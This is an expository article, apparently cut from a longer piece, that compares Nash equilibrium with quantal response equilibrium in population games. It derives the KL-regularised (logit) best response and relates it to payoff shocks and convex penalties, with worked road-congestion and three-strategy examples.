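# Quantal response equilibrium and KL-regularised best responses in population games, compared with Nash equilibrium

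## Population games, best responses and Nash equilibrium

A population game models a large number of small agents who each choose one strategy from a short list. The payoff of every strategy depends on how many agents use it. Commuters choosing between roads are the usual example. One driver makes no difference to the traffic, but together the drivers cause the delays they each face. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use these games to predict how a population will divide among its options.

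Nash equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium are two ways to make that prediction. Nash equilibrium describes a population of exact maximisers, in which every strategy in use earns the highest available payoff. Quantal response equilibrium describes agents who also want high payoffs but incur a penalty for departing from a default way of choosing. They shift towards better strategies without entirely abandoning worse ones. The quantal response prediction lies close to a Nash equilibrium when the penalty is small, but can be far from one when it is large. Nash equilibrium comes first here because quantal response equilibrium modifies it.

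### States and payoffs

Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, considers a population of total size one whose agents choose among n strategies. The population state x = (x_1, …, x_n) lists the share of agents using each strategy, so its entries are non-negative and sum to one. The game is a continuous function F that maps each state x to a payoff vector F(x), whose entry F_i(x) is the payoff to strategy i. Agents who use the same strategy earn the same payoff, which depends on the share of agents using each strategy and not on who those agents are. Each agent is negligible in size, so a single agent's switch of strategy changes neither x nor F(x).

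Suppose, for example, that two roads join a suburb to a city. Road A takes 10 minutes when it is empty and 20 minutes more if the whole population uses it. Road B takes 20 minutes when empty and also slows by 20 minutes under full use. Payoffs are delays with a minus sign:

F_A(x) = −(10 + 20x_A), F_B(x) = −(20 + 20x_B).

This is a small congestion game. In the general version, a route consists of several links, each link's delay depends on its traffic, and a route's payoff is minus the sum of the delays along it.

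Many other population games come from an ordinary two-player game. Suppose agents are matched at random to play a game with payoff matrix A, where A_ij is the payoff to strategy i against strategy j. An agent meets a user of strategy j with probability x_j, so the expected payoff to strategy i is F_i(x) = Σ_j A_ij x_j, or F(x) = Ax in matrix form. In the game of Hawk and Dove, two Hawks fight and get −1 each, a Hawk gets 2 against a Dove, which gets 0, and two Doves get 1 each. The population game then has F_H(x) = −x_H + 2x_D and F_D(x) = x_D. Random matching makes payoffs linear in the shares. Payoffs in traffic games are often nonlinear, since a road tends to run freely until it fills and then slows down quickly, and this is one reason to work with a general F.

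Some games involve several populations with different roles, such as buyers and sellers. Each population then has its own state, and x stacks these states into one vector, as F does with the payoffs. Suppose members of one population with state p meet members of another with state q, and the matrices A and B hold the payoffs of the first and second role. The payoff vectors are then Aq for the first population and Bᵀp for the second, where Bᵀ is B with rows and columns exchanged. In this kind of matching an agent's payoff does not depend on what the agent's own population does, but in congestion games it usually does. *Learning with Delayed Payoffs in Population Games using Kullback-Leibler Divergence Regularization* (Park and Leonard, 2023) gives an example with two groups of drivers who have different origins and destinations. Each group has three routes, and the groups' middle routes share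 a link, so each group slows down both itself and the other.

### Best response and Nash equilibrium

Let y be any distribution over the strategies. Then y·F(x) = Σ_i y_i F_i(x) is the average payoff that a tiny group with distribution y would earn at state x. A best response to x is a y that maximises this payoff. Because y·F(x) is a weighted average of the entries of F(x), it cannot exceed the largest entry, and it equals that entry only if y puts all its weight on strategies that earn it.

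A state x is a Nash equilibrium if x is a best response to itself. In words, every strategy in use earns the highest payoff available at that state. As an inequality, x·F(x) ≥ z·F(x) for every state z, or equivalently

(x − z)·F(x) ≥ 0 for all states z.

The same inequality covers several populations when x, z and F(x) are the stacked vectors. Choosing a z that differs from x only in one population's part gives the condition for that population. Sandholm uses a fixed-point theorem to show that every population game has at least one Nash equilibrium.

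In the two-road example, the delays are equal when 10 + 20x_A = 20 + 20x_B, which gives x_A = 3/4 and x_B = 1/4. Both roads then take 25 minutes, so F(x) = (−25, −25). The entries of x − z sum to zero, so (x − z)·F(x) = 0 for every z and the inequality holds. At an even split, (1/2, 1/2), the payoffs are (−20, −30), and the inequality fails for z = (1, 0) because the product is (−1/2)(−20) + (1/2)(−30) = −5.

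In equilibrium, only the strategies in use must have equal payoffs. If road B took 35 minutes when empty, everyone would take road A, with a travel time of 30 minutes. The inequality still holds at this equilibrium, since (x − z)·F(x) = 5z_B ≥ 0. In Park and Leonard's larger example, the only equilibrium has shares of 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9 on the three routes in each population, and all six routes have the same delay.

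When players are matched at random within one population, the population-game definition of Nash equilibrium agrees with the two-player definition. Sandholm notes in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that x is a Nash equilibrium of F(x) = Ax exactly when the two-player game with matrix A has a Nash equilibrium in which both players use x.

### Why the exact best response is awkward

The best-response rule works well as a definition, but it has some odd features as a description of behaviour. In the two-road game, the best response is for everyone to take road A when x_A is below 3/4 and road B when it is above 3/4. At exactly 3/4 every distribution is a best response, so the rule gives a whole set of answers rather than one. The switch between roads is also abrupt. At x_A = 0.749 road A is faster by 0.04 minutes, under three seconds, and at x_A = 0.751 road B is faster by the same amount.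 That change reverses the choice of every driver who reconsiders. If all of them reconsidered each morning based on the previous day's delays, the whole population would swing back and forth between the roads.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2005), in *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, object that exact best response needs "an extreme sensitivity of players' choices" to the precise state. An equation of motion that sends agents to their best responses is also discontinuous, so the standard theorems on differential equations do not apply to it, and it can have several solutions from one starting point. In a coordination game, suppose two agents who both choose strategy 1 get 1 each, two who both choose strategy 2 get 2 each, and a mismatch pays nothing. Then F(x) = (x_1, 2x_2), and (2/3, 1/3) is a Nash equilibrium at which both strategies earn 2/3. A population that starts there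 and follows exact best responses may stay, or may leave for either pure state at once or after any delay.

Indifference causes a further difficulty, probably the most serious one for interpreting Nash equilibrium. At (3/4, 1/4) no driver has a reason to prefer one road to the other, so drivers' preferences don't explain the three-to-one split, which is needed only to keep the delays equal. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001, Lecture 14) discuss interpreting such a mixture as the steady-state frequencies of actions in large populations. They add that anyone who adopts this interpretation must specify the evolutionary forces that rule out other steady situations.

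In some games it is easy to see what such a force would be. If too many drivers take road A, it becomes the slower road and some of them have a reason to switch. Hawk and Dove works the same way around its equilibrium of (1/2, 1/2), where both strategies earn 1/2. In the coordination game the incentives push away from the equilibrium. If slightly more than two thirds of the agents use strategy 1, it earns more than strategy 2, and the imbalance grows. All three mixtures are Nash equilibria, and one can tell them apart only by looking at payoffs near the equilibrium.

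A smooth choice rule removes both the jump in best responses and the ambiguity when payoffs tie, because it assigns each payoff vector a single distribution over actions that changes gradually with payoffs.

### Contractive games and potential games

Two classes of game make the behaviour around equilibrium much easier to analyse. A game is contractive if

(w − z)·(F(w) − F(z)) ≤ 0 for all states w and z,

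and strictly contractive if the product is negative whenever w and z differ. Suppose the population moves from z to w. The condition then means that the strategies that gain users do not, on balance, gain payoff relative to the strategies that lose them. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, who used the older name "stable games", speak of self-defeating externalities.

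The two-road game is strictly contractive. If the share on road A is larger by d in w than in z, road A is 20d minutes slower and road B 20d minutes faster, so the product is −40d². Any congestion game whose delays rise with traffic is contractive. Zero-sum games are also contractive, but not strictly. When one population plays a symmetric zero-sum game, A_ji = −A_ij, so the terms in (w − z)·A(w − z) cancel in pairs and the product is zero. Rock-Paper-Scissors is strictly contractive if the gain from a win is larger than the loss from a defeat. If the two are equal, the product is always zero, and if the loss is larger, the game is not contractive. The only equilibrium is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in each case, so a unique equilibrium does not imply that a game is contractive.

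When two populations are randomly matched, the game is contractive only if the underlying two-player game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. A strictly contractive game needs some interaction within a population, and traffic has a lot of it. Contractive games matter because their Nash equilibria form a convex set (a single point if the game is strictly contractive), and because many adjustment processes, including the one based on smooth choice, converge in these games.

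A game is a potential game if there is a function f of the state, called the potential, with F_i(x) = ∂f/∂x_i for every strategy i. When payoffs are differentiable, this holds if and only if an additional user of strategy i affects the payoff of strategy j exactly as much as an additional user of j affects the payoff of i. Congestion games satisfy this condition because two routes affect each other only through the links they share. Common-interest games, in which two matched agents always receive the same payoff, also satisfy it. The coordination game above is a common-interest game.

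In such a game, a switch to a better-paying strategy always raises f. This is why the class matters: one can study the incentives of a whole population as a single climb up one surface. The Nash equilibria are the states that satisfy the first-order conditions for maximising f over the possible shares. For the two roads,

f(x) = −(10x_A + 10x_A² + 20x_B + 10x_B²),

which is concave and has its only maximum at x_A = 3/4. A concave potential always makes a game contractive, so the two classes overlap, but neither contains the other. Standard Rock-Paper-Scissors is contractive and has no potential. The coordination game has the potential f(x) = (x_1² + 2x_2²)/2 and is not contractive: between the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) the product is 3. Its potential is convex, with local maxima at the two pure equilibria. The mixed equilibrium (2/3, 1/3) sits at the bottom of the valley between them, which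 is another way of seeing why nothing holds a population there.

The potential does not generally measure welfare. In the two-road game, the average delay is lowest, at about 24.4 minutes, when five eighths of the drivers take road A. At the Nash equilibrium it is 25 minutes, because drivers who join road A ignore the delay they cause others. Park and Leonard's equilibrium does minimise average delay, but this depends on every delay in their example being proportional to traffic. This makes the potential proportional to the average payoff, so both are highest at the same state.

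### Entropy and KL divergence

What remains is a way to measure how far an agent's choice departs from a default. Entropy is the simpler quantity. For a distribution y over n strategies,

H(y) = −Σ_i y_i ln y_i,

with the convention that 0 ln 0 = 0. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when all the weight is on one strategy and reaches its maximum, ln n, when the weights are equal.

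Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares y with a second distribution θ, the reference distribution, whose entries are all positive:

D(y||θ) = Σ_i y_i ln(y_i/θ_i).

The logarithm is positive for strategies with y_i > θ_i and negative for those with y_i < θ_i. The average of these logarithms, weighted by y_i, is never negative and is zero only when y = θ.

Take the equilibrium shares of the two-road game, y = (3/4, 1/4), and an even reference, θ = (1/2, 1/2). Then

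D(y||θ) = 0.75 ln 1.5 + 0.25 ln 0.5 ≈ 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131.

A driver who always took road A would be much further from the reference, at ln 2 ≈ 0.693. With a uniform reference, D(y||θ) always equals ln n − H(y). Here the entropy of y is about 0.562, and 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131. Penalising KL divergence from uniform play is therefore the same, apart from a constant, as rewarding entropy. This equivalence does not hold for any other reference. If the default were to take road A nine times in ten, so that θ = (0.9, 0.1), the same y would have a divergence of about 0.092, and the even split, which has the highest entropy, would be further away, at about 0.511.

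KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Swapping them in the first calculation changes the result from 0.131 to 0.144. From here on, the agent's choice comes first and the default second.

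## How a KL penalty turns a best response into a smooth choice rule

An agent in a population game faces the payoff vector F(x) and is too small to change it. For a single decision, then, F(x) is just a fixed list of numbers, r = (r_1, …, r_n). An exact maximiser chooses a distribution y that makes y·r as large as possible. Suppose instead that the agent starts from a reference distribution θ and pays a price η > 0 for each unit of KL divergence from it. The agent's problem is now to

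maximise y·r − η D(y||θ) over all distributions y.

The penalty might represent effort, the resources used to gather information, or features of the payoffs that an outside observer cannot see. The solution is the same under each interpretation.

### Solving for the choice probabilities

Written out, the objective is Σ_i y_i r_i − η Σ_i y_i ln(y_i/θ_i), and the entries of y must sum to one. Attach a Lagrange multiplier μ to that constraint. The derivative of y_i ln(y_i/θ_i) is ln(y_i/θ_i) + 1, so the first-order condition for strategy i is

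r_i − η ln(y_i/θ_i) − η − μ = 0.

Solving for y_i gives θ_i exp(r_i/η) times exp(−1 − μ/η). The second factor is the same for every strategy, so it only scales the entries until they sum to one. Hence

y_i = θ_i exp(r_i/η) / Z, with Z = Σ_j θ_j exp(r_j/η).

This is the KL-regularised best response, which Park and Leonard's agents use to revise their strategies. Moving a little probability from strategy j to strategy i raises the expected payoff by r_i − r_j per unit of probability moved, and raises the penalty by η[ln(y_i/θ_i) − ln(y_j/θ_j)]. By the first-order condition, these two amounts are equal at the solution for every pair of strategies.

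A first-order condition finds a candidate and leaves open whether some other distribution does better. A tutorial on statistical learning theory, *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), settles the matter in two lines. Call the candidate y*. Its formula implies ln(y_i/y*_i) = ln(y_i/θ_i) − r_i/η + ln Z, and averaging this over any distribution y gives

y·r − η D(y||θ) = η ln Z − η D(y||y*).

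Since D(y||y*) is zero at y = y* and positive everywhere else, the objective reaches its maximum, η ln Z, only at y*. This argument also covers distributions that put zero weight on some strategies, where the derivative does not exist. Playing y instead of y* lowers the agent's objective by exactly η D(y||y*).

The solution always lies in the interior of the simplex, the set of all distributions. Every strategy gets some probability, however bad it is, because exponentials and the entries of θ are positive. Since ln(y_i/θ_i) falls without limit as y_i approaches zero, moving a small enough amount of probability onto an unused strategy reduces the penalty by more than any payoff disadvantage.

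Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, call penalties with this property steep. Their example of a non-steep penalty is half the sum of squared probabilities. With this penalty and payoffs of 1, 0.5 and 0, the choice probabilities are (0.75, 0.25, 0), so the worst strategy is never chosen. Both kinds of penalty give a unique answer because both are strictly convex.

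The order of the arguments in the KL term also matters. If the penalty were η D(θ||y) instead, the solution would be y_i = ηθ_i/(m − r_i), where the constant m makes the entries sum to one. For the same three payoffs, with a uniform reference and η = 0.25, this rule puts 7.5% of the probability on the worst strategy, compared with 1.6% under the exponential formula.

### Logit choice and the effect of the reference

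When θ is uniform, its entries cancel and the formula becomes

y_i = exp(r_i/η) / Σ_j exp(r_j/η).

This is the logit choice rule, known as softmax in machine learning. With a uniform reference, the KL penalty amounts to a reward for entropy, so a logit agent maximises y·r + ηH(y). Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) derive the logit rule from this objective in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* and call η the "noise level".

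The KL penalty can be replaced with a constraint. In *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs*, Evans and Prokopenko (2021) describe an agent who maximises expected payoff subject to a minimum entropy in its choices. The solution is again the logit formula, with the multiplier on the entropy constraint in place of η. An observer who sees only the choice probabilities cannot tell whether the agent faces a KL penalty or a minimum entropy requirement.

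For a general θ, one can split the logarithm in the penalty and regroup the terms:

y·r − η D(y||θ) = Σ_i y_i (r_i + η ln θ_i) + ηH(y).

The right-hand side is the objective of a logit agent whose payoff from strategy i includes a bonus of η ln θ_i. Since every θ_i is below one, each "bonus" is really a deduction, but only the differences between them matter. A strategy with twice the reference weight of another has an advantage worth η ln 2, or about 0.69η, in payoff units. The same fact in terms of odds is

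y_i/y_j = (θ_i/θ_j) × exp((r_i − r_j)/η).

The odds of choosing one action over another are the reference policy's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the payoff difference. In *Blending Data-Driven Priors in Dynamic Games* (2024), which studies games that unfold over time, the solution is likewise a rescaled product of two densities, one of which is the reference policy.

### A worked example

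Suppose three strategies have payoffs r = (1, 0.5, 0) and η = 1. The exponentials of r_i/η are 2.718, 1.649 and 1. If the reference θ is uniform, dividing them by their sum of 5.367 gives y = (0.506, 0.307, 0.186). If θ is instead (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), which favours the worst strategy, the products θ_i exp(r_i/η) are 0.272, 0.495 and 0.6, their sum is 1.366, and y = (0.199, 0.362, 0.439). The agent chooses the two better strategies more often than under θ, but still chooses the worst one most often.

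For η = 0.25 the exponentials are much further apart, at 54.6, 7.39 and 1. The table gives all four cases, with rounded figures.

| Reference θ | η | Choice y | Average payoff | Penalty | Payoff minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | (0.506, 0.307, 0.186) | 0.660 | 0.078 | 0.582 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | (0.867, 0.117, 0.016) | 0.925 | 0.164 | 0.761 |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 1 | (0.199, 0.362, 0.439) | 0.380 | 0.068 | 0.312 |
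| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.25 | (0.660, 0.268, 0.072) | 0.794 | 0.265 | 0.528 |

The penalty in the fourth column of numbers is larger at the lower η because the divergence grows more than fourfold, while the penalty per unit of divergence falls to a quarter.

With the skewed reference, the path between the two values of η has a twist. As η falls from 1, the middle strategy overtakes the worst one at η ≈ 0.72 and is the most common choice until η ≈ 0.46, where the best strategy passes it. Its own share first rises, to a peak of about 38% at η ≈ 0.56, and then falls towards zero. The explanation is that, with precision λ = 1/η, differentiating the formula gives

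dy_i/dλ = y_i (r_i − y·r).

As precision rises, a strategy gains probability if its payoff is above the agent's current average and loses probability if it is below. The middle strategy has a payoff of 0.5, so its probability rises until the average, which starts at the default's 0.25, reaches 0.5, and then falls. Biologists call this equation the replicator dynamic and use it to model strategies that spread in proportion to their success. Gao and Pavel (2017) point out the connection in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*. With fixed payoffs, raising precision from zero moves the choice probabilities along the same path that a replicating population would follow from θ.

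### Ties and extreme values of η

If all payoffs are equal, the exponentials cancel and y = θ. Park and Leonard describe θ as a bias because it determines the choice when payoffs are equal.

When η is very large, every exp(r_i/η) is close to one, so y approaches θ. With the penalty included, y is at least as good for the agent as θ, so η D(y||θ) cannot exceed the payoff gain y·r − θ·r. The divergence is therefore at most the range of the payoffs divided by η.

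If we divide every term in the formula by the exponential for the highest payoff, the terms for inferior strategies vanish as η approaches zero, and those for the best strategies keep their reference weights. The limit is therefore a best response, and strategies that tie for best share the probability in proportion to θ. For example, with payoffs (1, 1, 0) and θ = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the limit is (1/4, 3/4, 0).

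*Nash without Numbers* (2026), which studies games without numerical payoffs, lists four requirements for a regularised best response. It should equal the target distribution under full regularisation and be a best response under zero regularisation. At any level in between, it should be unique and change continuously with the other players' behaviour. The KL rule meets the first two requirements in the limits just described and the other two for every positive η.

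The gap between payoffs determines how small η must be for the rule to resemble a best response. In the two-road game, every exact maximiser chose the faster road even when it led by only 0.04 minutes. With η equal to one minute, a logit driver takes road A with probability 0.51 when A leads by that much and 0.49 when B does. Lowering η to 0.01 minutes would change these probabilities to about 0.98 and 0.02, close to the abrupt switch of an exact maximiser. For any fixed η, however, the agent almost ignores gaps that are small enough.

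Values of η between the extremes can also be useful. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applied this objective to a program for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game with simultaneous moves. The reference was a policy trained to imitate human players. With an infinite penalty, the program copied the reference, which predicted human moves well but scored poorly. With no penalty, it scored well but predicted human moves badly. A weight of 0.1 kept the imitation policy's accuracy and raised its score by a factor of 1.4. A weight of 0.001 beat the search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy, probably because a good move in Diplomacy depends on anticipating what people will do. A penalty does not always raise payoffs, and it never does for a single decision with known payoffs.

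### Shifting and rescaling payoffs

Adding a constant c to every payoff multiplies every exponential by exp(c/η), which cancels, so the choice probabilities do not change. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) show in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that an older rule, the Luce ratio rule from mathematical psychology, lacks this property. It makes choice probabilities proportional to the payoffs themselves. For payoffs of 1, 0.5 and 0 it gives (2/3, 1/3, 0), but after adding 1 to each payoff it gives (4/9, 1/3, 2/9). It also fails when payoffs are negative, as they are for delays on a road.

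Hofbauer and Sandholm consider all rules that give each strategy a weight that increases with its own payoff and then divide by the total weight. They prove that, among these rules, only logit choice, where the weights are exponential in payoff, can come from maximising payoff minus a smooth, steep and strictly convex penalty.

Multiplying every payoff by a positive number c changes the choices exactly as dividing η by c would, because payoffs and η enter the formula only as the ratios r_i/η. Payoffs of (4, 2, 0) with η = 1 therefore produce the same choices as the table shows for payoffs of (1, 0.5, 0) with η = 0.25. η is measured in the same units as the payoffs, such as minutes or dollars, so whether it is small depends on the size of the payoff differences. Goeree and colleagues plot two logit curves for a choice between two actions, with precisions of 0.2 and 2. An action that pays 2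 more than its rival gets about 60% of the choices on the first curve and 98% on the second. Multiplying the payoffs by ten would turn the first curve into the second.

Papers differ on whether a larger parameter means a stronger or weaker penalty, so comparing their formulas requires checking each paper's convention. Gao and Pavel's λ is 1/η, while the λ of Jacob and colleagues is η itself. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) uses η for precision, so a large η there means a weak penalty.

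### The value of the problem

At the solution, the payoff minus the penalty equals

V(r) = η ln Z = η ln Σ_i θ_i exp(r_i/η).

The last column of the table shows this number. For η = 1 and a uniform reference, it is ln(5.367/3) ≈ 0.582. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, interpret V as a certainty equivalent, the sure payoff that is worth as much to the agent as the chance to make this choice with limited resources. V is close to the highest payoff when η is close to zero, and close to θ·r, the average payoff of the default, when η is very large. As η rises, V falls at a rate equal to D(y||θ).

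The value function also limits how much payoff the agent gives up. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so V is at least r_b + η ln θ_b, where b is a best strategy. The average payoff y·r is at least V because the penalty is never negative, so it falls short of the maximum by at most η ln(1/θ_b). With a uniform reference this limit is η ln n, which matches the bounds that Gao and Pavel state for the unweighted sum of exponentials. In the example with η = 0.25, the limit is 0.275 for the uniform reference and 0.576 for the skewed one, and the actual shortfalls are 0.075 and 0.206. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of θ_b, a small reference weight on the best strategy need not cause a large loss. With a weight of one in a million and η = 0.01, the agent would lose at most 0.14.

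Differentiating V recovers the choice rule: ∂V/∂r_i = y_i. If the payoff to strategy i rises slightly, the agent gains in proportion to how often it uses that strategy. Adjusting y in response adds only a second-order gain, since y was already optimal. In the example, with η = 1 and a uniform reference, raising the first payoff from 1 to 1.1 increases V by 0.052, close to the first-order estimate of 0.1 × 0.506 = 0.051.

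### How choices respond to payoffs

Differentiating once more shows how the choice itself moves. Since ln y_i = ln θ_i + r_i/η − ln Z and the derivative of ln Z with respect to r_j is y_j/η,

∂y_i/∂r_i = y_i(1 − y_i)/η, and ∂y_i/∂r_j = −y_i y_j/η for j ≠ i.

In matrix form the derivative is (1/η)(Diag(y) − yyᵀ), where Diag(y) is the diagonal matrix with entries y_i and yyᵀ has entries y_i y_j. The reference affects the derivative only through y. Raising one strategy's payoff increases its probability and lowers the others in proportion to their current shares. When the first payoff in the example rises from 1 to 1.1, the choice probabilities change from (0.506, 0.307, 0.186) to (0.531, 0.292, 0.177).

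This proportional loss is a known weakness of logit choice. The odds between two strategies depend only on those two strategies, so adding a third lowers both probabilities by the same proportion. Evans and Prokopenko give the old example of a traveller who is indifferent between a car and a blue bus and chooses each half the time. If the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical, logit choice gives each option one third, although the colour of a bus should not make anyone drive less. Evans and Prokopenko suggest that a model with a prior, which is the role of θ here, avoids the problem, but this is only partly right. With θ = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) the car does keep its half, but only because the modeller has divided the bus's reference weight between the two colours. Once θ is fixed, the odds between any two options are still independent of a third.

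The derivative matrix is symmetric, so a small rise in r_j changes y_i by as much as the same rise in r_i changes y_j. Its rows sum to zero because adding a constant to every payoff has no effect. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that a smooth choice rule that can reach every interior distribution comes from a smooth, steep, strictly convex penalty exactly when the rule's derivative matrix has these two properties and is positive definite for payoff changes that sum to zero.

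The last condition has a statistical meaning for the KL rule. If payoffs change in the direction v = (v_1, …, v_n), the choice shifts towards the strategies that gain, and v·(Diag(y) − yyᵀ)v is the variance of v_i when one draws strategy i with probability y_i. The response is strong when the agent's probability is spread over strategies whose payoffs change by different amounts, and weak when nearly all of it is on one strategy. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) uses this variance to find the steepest possible response. If v has length one, the variance is at most 1/2, and it approaches that value when two strategies have half the probability each and their payoffs move in opposite directions.

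The choice therefore moves by at most 1/(2η) times the change in payoffs. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that this bound holds for all p-norms, the standard ways of measuring a vector's length, and that no smaller constant works. Gao and Pavel had given a bound of 1/η. In the example, the payoff change of 0.1 moves the choice by 0.031, within the bound of 0.05. As η approaches zero, the bound grows to infinity, and the response at a tie between two strategies, where it is steepest, becomes the jump of the exact best response.

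## What the penalty can stand for: payoff shocks, control costs and information costs

Economists have derived the choice rule that the KL penalty produces from quite different assumptions about people, each giving a different reason why an agent would behave as if it faced the penalty. Agents may make no errors at all, but have reasons that an outsider cannot see. They may know which strategy is best but be unable to carry out that choice reliably. Or they may not know which strategy is best, and finding out takes effort. All three explanations can give logit choice probabilities in a single decision, but they have different implications for whether an unusual choice is an error, how much payoff the agent loses by it, and when it should become rarer.

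### Exact maximisers with private shocks

Suppose strategy i gives an agent r_i + ε_i, where only the agent knows the shock ε_i, and the agent takes the strategy with the highest total. Let the shocks be independent draws from the extreme-value distribution

P(ε_i ≤ s) = exp(−exp(−s/η − γ)),

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant and makes the average shock zero. The standard deviation is about 1.28η, so η now measures the size of the shocks.

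A change of variable leads to the logit rule. Define U_i = exp(−(r_i + ε_i)/η − γ), which is small when the total payoff is large. The agent therefore picks the strategy with the smallest U_i. The distribution of the shocks implies P(U_i > u) = exp(−u exp(r_i/η)), which is the distribution of the waiting time for an alarm that rings at rate exp(r_i/η). The probability that alarm i rings before all the others is

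∫ exp(r_i/η) exp(−u Σ_j exp(r_j/η)) du = exp(r_i/η) / Σ_j exp(r_j/η),

with u running from zero to infinity. Adding η ln θ_i to each shock gives the KL-regularised best response for a general reference, so on this account θ stands for average advantages that the payoff function leaves out, such as a nicer view from one of the roads.

Among independent shocks, only those with an extreme-value distribution give logit choice in general. Matějka and McKay (2015) note this result in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* and add that nobody has a clear economic or psychological reason why shocks should follow this distribution.

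When the shocks are private and their distribution is common knowledge, the agents are playing a game of incomplete information. A strategy is then a rule that assigns an action to every shock the agent might receive. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of rules, one for each agent, each optimal given the others, and a quantal response equilibrium is the distribution of actions that those rules produce. Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, used such random payoffs to give mixed equilibria a new rationale, now known as purification.

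In the two-road game with shocks of scale η = 1 minute, about 72.6% of drivers take road A in equilibrium, and road A is 0.97 minutes faster. The other 27.4% take road B because their private shocks favour it by more than 0.97 minutes. Nobody randomises and almost nobody is indifferent. With η = 0.01, the share on road A is 74.97%, very close to the Nash share of 75%. The shocks determine which road each driver takes, so there is no need to explain why indifferent drivers would split three to one.

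Quantal response models attach a shock to each of a player's own actions, whereas Harsanyi attached one to every combination of all players' actions. Liu and Maccheroni (2023), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, note this difference and ask what players must believe about each other for the equilibrium to follow. In their matching pennies example, each player picks heads or tails, and one wins 1 if the choices match while the other wins 1 if they differ. Each action carries a shock drawn uniformly between −2 and 2. Whatever a player believes, heads is the better choice if its shock exceeds that of tails by at least 1, which happens with probability 9/32. Each player can therefore expect the other to play heads at least 9/32 of the time, and the same holds for tails. With beliefs limited to that range, a smaller gap between the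 shocks is enough to settle the choice, so the bound rises to about 0.40. Repeating the argument brings the bound to 1/2, the quantal response equilibrium.

In another version, where one payoff is 9 and the shocks are much smaller, the same reasoning gives bounds close to zero. The equilibrium there also requires players to have correct beliefs about the distribution of actions. That requirement is less demanding in a large population that plays repeatedly, because drivers can observe the delays.

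### From shocks to a penalty

Hofbauer and Sandholm proved in 2002 that the link between extreme-value shocks and the entropy penalty is a special case of a general result. If the shocks, which may be correlated, have a joint density that is positive everywhere, and the resulting choice probabilities C(r) vary smoothly with the payoffs r, then there is a smooth, strictly convex and steep penalty c(y) such that C(r) is the unique maximiser of y·r − c(y).

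The proof starts with agents whose totals for strategies i and j are nearly equal and higher than their totals for any other strategy. A small rise in r_j moves some of them from i to j, and the same rise in r_i would move equally many from j to i, so ∂C_i/∂r_j = ∂C_j/∂r_i. Because C is smooth and its derivative matrix is symmetric, C is the gradient of some function W. Symmetric effects of strategies on each other's payoffs give a potential game its potential in the same way. Here W(r) is the expected highest total payoff, E max_i(r_i + ε_i), which is convex in r.

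Next comes the Legendre transform, an operation that exchanges a convex function of payoffs for a convex function of probabilities:

c(y) = max over r of [y·r − W(r)].

Applying the transform again recovers W(r) as the maximum over y of y·r − c(y). The maximiser is the gradient of W at r, which is C(r). An agent who maximises y·r − c(y) therefore makes the same choices, on average, as one who receives the shocks. For extreme-value shocks, W(r) = η ln Σ_i exp(r_i/η), and its transform is the entropy penalty −ηH(y).

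Some penalties do not correspond to any shock model, because shock models must satisfy further conditions on how strategies substitute for each other. When the payoff r_j rises, strategy i loses users, but it loses fewer if r_k is already high, because some of the agents who would have moved from i to j have already gone to k. This means that ∂²C_i/∂r_j∂r_k must be positive for any three different strategies i, j and k.

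Hofbauer and Sandholm's counterexample is the penalty −Σ_i ln y_i, which up to scale and a constant is the reversed divergence D(θ||y) with a uniform reference. It gives C_i = 1/(m − r_i), where m makes the probabilities sum to one. The second derivative then has the same sign as

C_i + C_j + C_k − (Σ_l C_l³)/(Σ_l C_l²).

With three strategies, the first three terms sum to one and the fraction is less than one, so the expression is positive. With a fourth strategy, the first three terms can sum to much less than one. At (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85) the expression is about 0.15 − 0.84, which is negative, so no distribution of shocks can produce this rule when there are four or more strategies.

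Among the ratio rules C_i = w(r_i)/Σ_j w(r_j), with w increasing, only logit choice can come from a penalty, so it is also the only one that payoff shocks can produce. A choice rule that comes from a penalty has a symmetric derivative matrix. For ratio rules, symmetry requires w(r_i)w′(r_j) = w′(r_i)w(r_j), so w′/w is the same constant at every payoff and w is exponential.

Other ratio rules can still describe people who make mistakes. Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, considers someone who picks the better of two options 90% of the time when they are worth 0 and 1, but only 60% when they are worth 100 and 101. Logit choice excludes this pattern because it depends only on payoff differences. Ke allows any increasing weight function w and measures the tendency to err by w/w′, which equals the constant η for the logit rule.

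### Shocks whose dependence nobody knows

Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem assumes a known joint distribution of shocks. Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, argue that players often cannot know it. A retailer who tries one price each week can learn how far profit at that price differs from the forecast, but never sees what another price would have earned that week. The retailer can therefore learn the distribution of each shock but not how the shocks depend on one another. Gui and Taşkesen assume that players are optimistic and adopt, out of all joint distributions that fit the known individual ones, the one with the highest expected maximum payoff.

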